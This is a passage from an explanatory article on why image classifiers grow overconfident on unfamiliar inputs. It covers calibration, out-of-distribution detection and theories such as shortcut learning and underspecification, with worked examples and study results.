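As long as the same units stay above zero, the network computes one weighted sum of its inputs for each class. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own weighted sums. The regions are convex, meaning a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

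Multiplying every number in an input by a growing factor α moves the input along a straight line, and once it leaves a convex region it can't return. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. There, each class's score is a constant plus a slope times α, so the score with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin. Softmax turns this margin into a confidence that approaches 1. The proof covers almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the last region.

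An invented example with a single input shows the effect. A network sorts fruit by diameter x, in centimetres, after training on plums and apples between 4 and 9 centimetres wide:

plum score = max(0, 8 − x)

apple score = max(0, x − 6)

| Diameter | Plum score | Apple score | Confidence in "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 7 cm | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 cm | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 30 cm (a watermelon) | 0 | 24 | 0.99999999996 |

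The network labels the watermelon an apple with more confidence than it gives any real apple. A radial basis function network, whose response fades with distance from stored examples, would give each label a confidence of about 0.5 for the watermelon. Hein and colleagues also proved a general version of this result.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. It also doesn't cover vision transformers, which mix patches in a way that isn't piecewise linear. To test whether the effect also occurs with valid images, the researchers scaled up random noise until a network's confidence was 0.999, then clipped the pixel values to the normal range. Standard networks trained on four image datasets still gave a confidence above 0.95 to at least 98.7% of the clipped images.

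They then trained networks to spread their confidence evenly over the classes on noise images, including the worst noise image a search could find nearby. The table gives the confidence that two networks trained on CIFAR-10 had in their top class, averaged over images.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |
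| house numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100, with other kinds of object | 0.764 | 0.764 |

The training worked on noise and house numbers but made no difference on ordinary photographs of new objects, which a classifier is much more likely to be given.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured this by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence:

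expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin × gap between accuracy and mean confidence)

Suppose a network labels 60 images with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 90% of them right, then labels another 40 with a confidence of 0.65 and gets 50% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.09.

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. One likely reason is that a large network can label almost every training image correctly and can then reduce the loss further only by raising its confidence.

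The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a number T before the softmax. According to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), the best T is typically above 1, which lowers the confidence. For the cat that the classifier in the first section labelled a car, T = 2 would reduce the confidence from 0.87 to 0.70 without changing the label. For the watermelon, the confidence would still be 0.999994.

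Calibration is also an average over one set of images. Developers choose the temperature T using photographs similar to the training data, and the method does not guarantee that the model will stay calibrated on other kinds of images.

### Testing a detector of unfamiliar images

A detector can be useful without calibration if it gives familiar images higher scores than unfamiliar ones. The system accepts an image if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects it. Suppose the scores are as follows:

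| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| 20 familiar | ten at 0.99, five at 0.90, four at 0.70, one at 0.40 |
| 5 unfamiliar | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 |

AUROC, the area under the curve used in the pneumonia study, is here the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. The familiar image scores higher in 83 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The second standard measure is the false-positive rate when recall, the share of familiar images accepted, is fixed at 95%. A threshold of 0.70 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar images and two of the five unfamiliar ones, so the false-positive rate is 40%. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore still miss a large share of unfamiliar images.

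Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used the simplest possible score, the model's confidence in its top label, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. This confidence was misleading as a probability, since a CIFAR-10 network gave photographs of scenes an average of 0.72 although none of its ten labels applied. But it was useful for ranking images. Familiar images usually scored higher than the scenes, and confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.95. It also separated the network's correct labels from its errors with an AUROC of 0.93.

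Other detectors use the features from which the network computes its class scores. The best-known family measures the Mahalanobis distance to the average features of each class. If the features vary independently, it is:

squared distance = sum over features of (feature − class average)² ÷ variance of the feature

Dividing by the variance makes a small departure from the average count heavily when the feature varies little across training images. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 0.1, and an image is 0.5 away from the average on both, the first feature adds 0.25 to the distance and the second adds 25. The full version also corrects for features that vary together. An image that is far from even the nearest class is marked as unfamiliar.

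### How training changes detection

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting unfamiliar images only up to a point, although researchers had commonly assumed that detection improves with accuracy. The study tested 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods, and combined each with 21 detectors and eight collections of unfamiliar images. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, then fell slightly. The correlation in this decline was only −0.08, so the result mainly shows that further gains in accuracy brought no gain in detection.

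How well a detector suited the network's training method accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of the detector or the training method alone. Several leading detectors worked best on the standard network, probably because their designers had developed them on it. Training methods that blend images together change the features these detectors rely on.

The study also found a conflict between detecting unfamiliar images and detecting the network's errors. Highest confidence separated unfamiliar images from correctly labelled familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.907, but from mislabelled familiar ones with an AUROC of only 0.677. GRAM, a detector based on statistics from many layers, scored 0.897 in both cases, but it was no better than chance (0.500) at telling the network's correct labels from its errors.

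### Harder tests and inflated scores

Most benchmarks take their unfamiliar images from a separate collection, so a detector may respond to differences in style or camera. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, avoided this by looking for mistakes in ImageNet's own validation set. They began with 2,597 images that an earlier project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Trained annotators compared each image with similar classes, using image searches and a description from GPT-5.4. The annotators agreed that 655 showed something outside every class, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

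The best detector for EVA-02, a strong vision transformer, accepted 65.0% of these images as familiar at 95% recall. The figure was 16.9% on an earlier benchmark that its makers had also checked by hand, and 1.2% on photographs of plants. The new images are much harder than typical unfamiliar pictures because they had already misled ImageNet's original annotators, so 65% is not an estimate of how often detectors fail in use. The result does show that detectors struggle when something unfamiliar closely resembles a known class.

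CLIP-type models did worse at first, accepting at least 71.8% of the images from outside the classes. They improved when the researchers added names for things outside the classes and rejected images that matched those names better than the class names. When a language model suggested the added names, choosing close relatives of each class, the best model accepted 51%. With the true names of the 522 things in the test, it accepted only 6.0%. These models' features evidently distinguish the barb from the ray, but the method requires someone to supply the name "Denison barb" beforehand. The test did not cover doubt that a chat model might express in words.

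Some detectors also learn from examples of unfamiliar images, and researchers usually test them on other images from the same collection. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compared this with testing detectors on a collection they had not learned from. The table gives average AUROC.

| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new collection |
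|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| one constant, on a separate validation set | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| a linear rule on 13 summary measures | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| a linear rule on all the features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, the detector that gained most from fitting lost about three-quarters of that gain when tested on a collection not used for fitting. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than a detector with no fitting. It had learned to recognise particular collections, as the pneumonia networks had learned to recognise the hospital. Adjusting a single constant, which is the most common practice, did not cause this problem.

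### New members of a known class

In all these tests the unfamiliar image belongs to none of the model's classes. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied a case closer to the overturned bus, where the right label is still available. They trained networks to recognise broad categories using some members of each, then tested them on other members. A network might learn "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars, then have to label a ship. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

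| Categories | Accuracy, familiar members | Accuracy, new members | Confidence, familiar members | Confidence, new members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 broad ImageNet categories | 91.0% | 60.7% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 17 kinds of animal | 89.2% | 56.8% | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 26 kinds of man-made object | 84.0% | 45.3% | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 25 orders of living things | 76.2% | 63.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 |

For new members, accuracy fell much further than confidence, which dropped by 9.9 percentage points on average. When the researchers used blur, noise and similar damage to distort familiar images just enough to cause the same loss of accuracy, confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points, a clearer warning of errors.

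Standard remedies helped only partly. Temperature scaling, tuned on familiar members, reduced the calibration error on new ones from 21.7 to 17.8 points in the first row and from 19.3 to 8.3 in the last. A confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar members flagged at most 16% of new ones. The Mahalanobis distance was slightly worse than chance at telling the two apart, probably because training on only the broad label doesn't require the network to separate that label's members.

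More varied training reduced the difference in calibration error between new and familiar members. When Su and colleagues raised the number of members per category from one to four, without adding images, the difference fell from 31 to 23 points. Starting from a network already trained on all of ImageNet's classes reduced the difference in the first row of the table from 19.2 to 12.8 points. The networks in the table started from random weights, so the table probably overstates how overconfident models with broader training are. The researchers did not test vision-language models.

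### Confident errors that detectors miss

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for wrong labels that a system would accept because the confidence is high. They compared 20 scores for detecting these errors on distorted photographs, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The model's confidence in its top label was hard to beat. On one vision transformer it separated correct labels from errors with an AUROC of 0.854, while the original Mahalanobis detector scored 0.423, worse than chance. The Mahalanobis detector measures how unusual an image is, but a model can label an unusual image correctly or mislabel an ordinary-looking one.

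Their own method, CANARY, is based on the fact that confidence reduces hundreds of features to one number, so many changes in the features barely affect it. CANARY removes the feature directions in which correctly classified training images vary most, since confidence already reflects most of that information. It then measures how far an image's remaining features are from those of training images in the predicted class, and combines this distance with the confidence.

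CANARY matched or improved on plain confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons, but the gains were usually very small. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on the vision transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 on the network that gained most. CANARY measures how typical an image's features are, so, as Shin and Kim acknowledge, it can't flag an image whose features are typical of the wrong class. For example, it wouldn't flag an overturned bus that produced the features of an ordinary snowplow.

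### What a car can do with a warning

Rejecting an image is sensible when no label fits and nothing depends on the answer, but an overturned school bus has a correct label and is still in the road after the classifier rejects it. The classifier might also give no warning, since Inception-v3 was highly confident that the photographed bus was a snowplow. When confidence is low, Guo and colleagues suggest that a car should rely more on its other sensors, but this helps only if the rest of the system has a safe way to respond. The Uber vehicle in Tempe had no safe way to respond when its software labelled the woman an "unknown object".

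Braking hard at every warning isn't practical either. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and a detector flags 60% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, as in the worked example. In 100,000 images, it would correctly flag 60 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about one warning in 84 would be real.

A car could instead use a broader label. If a classifier gives an overturned bus confidences of 0.4 for "snowplow", 0.3 for "garbage truck" and 0.2 for "school bus", these add up to 0.9 for "large vehicle", which is enough to justify stopping. This works only when the wrong labels are related to the right one, so it would not have helped with the rendered bus that Inception-v3 labelled a punching bag.

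## Theories of why good test scores do not carry over

The theorem about ReLU networks and the explanations for the altered panda (that tiny changes add up, or that faint patterns predict the label) mostly concern inputs that a camera would rarely produce. Other theories are proposed explanations of how a classifier can do well on its test set but badly on new, ordinary photographs that people find easy.

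### An upper limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error of any classifier that chooses between two classes:

error on new images ≤ error on old images + D + λ

D measures how far apart the two sets of images are for a particular family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the old images and some share of the new ones, and D is the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs. λ (lambda) is the total error of the best joint model, which is the classifier in the family with the lowest sum of errors on the old and new images.

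The limit holds because whenever the trained classifier gets a new image wrong, either the best joint model also gets it wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most D higher on new images than on old ones, and on old images they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding D to these errors gives the limit. With an error of 5% on old images, a D of 0.10 and a λ of 0.04, the error on new images is at most 19%.

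In the earlier example of swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, any classifier that is right about a picture before the swap is wrong about it afterwards. λ is therefore 1, and the limit correctly gives no guarantee about performance after the swap.

For real networks, the limit is usually too loose to be useful. In the pneumonia study, for example, a network identified which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. A classifier that always gives the same answer disagrees with this network on nearly all of one hospital's X-rays and almost none of the other's. D is therefore about 0.999 for any family that includes both classifiers, and the limit allows an error of 100%. Yet networks trained at one hospital did only somewhat worse at the other.

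Estimating D from a sample makes matters worse, because the limit then needs an extra term that grows with d, a measure of the family's flexibility:

extra term = 4 × √((2d × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) ÷ m)

Here m is the number of images from each source, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With d and m both at one million, the term is about 21, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1. λ is also a problem because measuring it requires labels for the new images. The theorem gives conditions that would guarantee success, but a high limit doesn't mean the classifier will fail.

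### Shortcuts as the best solution to the training task

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that shortcuts are the common cause of many failures. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, size and position all predicted the label, and the network learned position. When the shapes moved to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance.

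A calculation shows why training can favour a shortcut. Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, which are equally common, using two cues. The animal's shape indicates the right label 90% of the time. The ground (grass for cows, sand for camels) agrees with the label in 95% of the training pictures. The cues are independent given the label, so among cows, for example, a misleading shape is no more common on sand than on grass. The best classifier for these pictures adds the evidence from the two cues, with these weights:

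weight of shape = ln(0.90 ÷ 0.10) = 2.20

weight of ground = ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.94

Whenever the cues conflict, the ground wins. The classifier therefore always gives the label that the ground suggests, and shape affects only its confidence.

| Classifier | Training pictures | Pictures with the ground cue reversed |
|---|---|---|
| shape alone, accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| both cues, accuracy | 95% | 5% |
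| both cues, mean confidence | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The classifier has learned its training data correctly, and a million more pictures in the same proportions would not change its weights. A clearer view of the animal would help, because if shape were right 99% of the time, its weight would be 4.60 and it would determine the answer whenever the cues conflicted. Shortcuts should therefore do the most harm when the object itself is hard to make out.

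### A preference for simple cues

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue that training favours simple cues even when other cues are more dependable. In one experiment, they placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Images in the first class combined a 0 with a car, and those in the second combined a 1 with a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy. Randomly swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, but swapping the vehicles had no effect. GoogLeNet can distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

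The digit's reliability could explain that result, since it predicted the label slightly better than the vehicle did. A second experiment rules out this explanation for artificial data. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number separated the classes with a single boundary but was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so a network using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted the label perfectly, but its values fell into seven bands that alternated between the classes, so separating them took six boundaries. Small networks relied entirely on the first number and scored about 94% to 95% on test examples. When the researchers removed that number, the networks learned the bands and scored 100%.

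Shah and colleagues also proved that, on a simpler dataset, a network with one hidden layer learns to put almost all its weight on the simple cue when a more complex one is equally good. Combining several networks or using adversarial training didn't solve the problem on their datasets.

Their measure of simplicity, the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes, is precise for lists of numbers, but there is no equally clear way to say whether grass is simpler than the shape of a cow. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) found that networks trained on real images, including Waterbirds, depend on only a few combinations of their inputs. That fits the theory but doesn't show that the networks passed over a better cue. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the preference for simplicity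 can do harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, if one group of images is more complex for the model than another.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the stars and moons example, an ordinary test score can't show which rule a network has learned. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores. Which of these models the developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training images.

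The experiment used 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed. It also used 30 copies of BiT, a large network pretrained on 300 million images, each fine-tuned on ImageNet with a different seed or starting weights. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets. The distortions are from ImageNet-C at its highest severity.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
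|---|---|---|
| ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, accuracy on pixelated pictures varied about 24 times as much as accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina showed a similar effect. Two of them had nearly the same calibration on images from four kinds of camera used in training but behaved quite differently from each other on images from a fifth.

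This is good evidence that a test score doesn't determine what a network has learned, but it explains little of the average drop in accuracy. Changing the random seed moved accuracy on pixelated pictures by a few points, while pixelation lowered it by 56. The errors also weren't all arbitrary. Two ResNet-50 networks gave the same label to about 49% of ObjectNet pictures, but each was right on only about 26%. They must therefore have given the same wrong label to at least 23% of the pictures, which suggests a common cause in the data or the design.

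*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds also raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model is better than another.

### Training for cues that stay reliable

If shortcuts cause these failures, training on images from several sources should help expose the shortcuts. Suppose the ground matches the label in 95% of pictures from one region but only 70% from another. Its best weight is 2.94 in the first region and 0.85 in the second, while the weight of shape is 2.20 in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to find features for which the same final classifier is best in every source, which should exclude the ground. Other methods, such as DANN and CORAL, make the features from different sources statistically alike to reduce something like D. This can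 do harm if it discards useful features, because λ may then rise.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with plain training across seven image collections, each with several sources. Each of the 45,900 networks was trained on all but one source in a collection and tested on the hidden one. The table gives accuracy on the hidden sources. PACS, one of the collections, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.

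| Method | Camera traps | PACS | Average of seven collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain training | 47.2% | 85.7% | 67.0% |
| IRM | 47.9% | 84.4% | 66.0% |
| DANN | 48.4% | 84.6% | 66.4% |
| CORAL | 46.4% | 86.0% | 67.2% |

None of the eight methods beat plain training by more than one point on average. Plain training also beat the earlier published results in the comparison, probably because the researchers used a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning.

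The exception was a collection of coloured digits, in which the link between colour and label changes from source to source. IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0% when the researchers chose each method's settings using the training sources. The scores rose to 70.2% for IRM and 58.5% for plain training when they used images from the hidden source instead. So IRM can remove the kind of shortcut it was designed for, but here that required seeing images from the new source first, which the method is largely meant to make unnecessary.

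Recent results are similar. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), IRM and plain training both scored 62.2% on PACS and were within half a point of each other on two other datasets. The paper's own method scored about 2 to 4 points higher. Other groups need to check such gains, because *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before 2020 to inconsistent testing.

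The weak results count against these remedies more than against the shortcut theory. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that it is unclear why anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to recognise cartoons.

### Modelling the whole picture

Geirhos and colleagues place part of the blame on discriminative learning, which uses any feature that separates the classes and never learns what a realistic example looks like. A generative classifier instead learns how probable each picture is within each class, P(X|Y), and chooses the class with the highest value of:

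P(image | class) × P(class)

A generative classifier would not help with the cows and camels. If it learned the two cues correctly, it would arrive at the same weights, 2.20 and 2.94, and would still classify a cow on sand as a camel. It should do better against simplicity bias, because a model that has to account for the whole picture can't ignore the truck below the digit. In the artificial data, a model that learned all 50 numbers would have 49 perfect cues to use. The two theories therefore differ on when generative classifiers should be more robust.

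### Camera traces and cues that spread

In the work on camera traces described earlier, Stojnić and colleagues deliberately strengthened a shortcut and found that networks relied on it more, as the theory predicts. A larger dataset can also contain a stronger shortcut. In the same study, the link between compression settings and classes was slightly stronger in a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, than in the standard one (0.067 against 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1), and networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces.

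The group then tried to reduce this sensitivity. Adding blurred, greyscale and recoloured pictures to a ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. This is weak evidence about the traces, because training on greyscale pictures might help with black and white sketches even if the traces do no harm. The group also tried a more specific remedy, adding one layer to a finished model and training that layer to hide the compression settings. This helped many of the models that were most sensitive to traces and sometimes hurt less sensitive ones, as one would expect if the traces were doing harm.

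Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied where a shortcut acts inside a network. They ran each picture through a classifier twice, once unchanged and once with a cue, such as the background behind a bird, removed or replaced. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the first run's activations at the cue's location with those from the second run. In early layers, this largely undid the cue's effect on the label. Typically, from about 60% of the way through the layers, the replacement had little effect because information about the cue had already spread to other locations.

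The picture that entered the network still contained the cue, although the paper's subtitle, which says that classifiers keep using cues "after they are removed", is easy to misread as saying otherwise. Deep networks mix information from different parts of a picture, so it is unsurprising that information about the cue spreads.

The study's comparison of remedies provides more evidence about the theories. The table gives accuracy for the combination of object and background on which the classifier does worst. In UrbanCars, both the scene and a second object are misleading cues.

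| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| plain training | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| retraining only the last layer, on balanced pictures | 89.8% | 66.2% |
| resetting the cue's location at a layer chosen for each picture | 93.8% | 77.3% |

Retraining the last layer can't create new features, so the networks must already have had useful information about the birds and cars and given it too little weight. This fits the calculation with the cows better than the extreme form of simplicity bias, in which a network doesn't use the better cue at all. However, these networks had first trained on ImageNet, where they could have learned about birds and cars without the misleading backgrounds. The reset method also needs someone to mark the cue in each picture, so it can't correct a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

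### Missing examples

A rival view is that most failures occur because the training data contain too few images of the new kind, and that more varied data will reduce these failures. The best evidence for this view is CLIP, whose robustness seems to come mainly from its varied training images. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) found that methods for handling new kinds of images work well on images that a CLIP-type model already matches with the right label, and poorly on the rest.

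CLIP models trained without sketches and paintings do much worse on them. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites this result to argue that the problem needs structural solutions instead of just more data. But the result can also support solving the problem with data, because it shows that suitable data works.

The cows and camels show how the two views can both be right. Suppose a share r of the training pictures comes from places where the ground cue is reversed. The ground then agrees with the label in this share of all the pictures:

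0.95 × (1 − r) + 0.05 × r = 0.95 − 0.9r

Once the share of exceptions, r, exceeds about 5.6%, the ground is a less reliable cue than shape. The best classifier then relies on shape and is right 90% of the time in both places. Adding more ordinary pictures, however many, would not have this effect.

Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger datasets alone will supply enough exceptions, because large datasets still contain systematic patterns. Training methods also matter. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) removed one image patch at a time to see which patches a model depended on. Models with the same design but different training differed substantially in how much they relied on patches outside the object.

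A controlled experiment could separate the explanations by independently varying the amount of data, the share of exceptions and the random seed. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the cows and camels, assuming that the ground is the simpler cue.

| Explanation | Ten times as many pictures, same proportions | One picture in ten with the ground cue reversed | A different random seed |
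|---|---|---|---|
| training weights cues by dependability | ground decides | shape decides | mostly the same errors |
| training prefers simple cues | ground decides | ground still decides | mostly the same errors |
| the training set lacks examples | little change | better, mainly on pictures like the added ones | different errors where the training pictures give no guidance |

D'Amour and colleagues make the connection in the last cell themselves, attributing underspecification to a lack of information in the training data. This is close to the missing-data view. But their networks shared wrong labels on ObjectNet, which suggests that underspecification can't be the only cause.

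Tracing a wrong label back to the training images may help explain a single error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) estimates how a small change in the weights that improves the network's answer on one training image would affect its answer on a test image. It then calculates which pixels of the training image matter most for that effect. If a cow on a beach is labelled a camel and the method highlights sand in photographs of camels, the network has probably learned sand as a shortcut for camels. If the method finds no influential image of a cow away from grass, the training set may lack the examples the network needs. This is only indirect evidence, because the method can highlight only what is in the training images.
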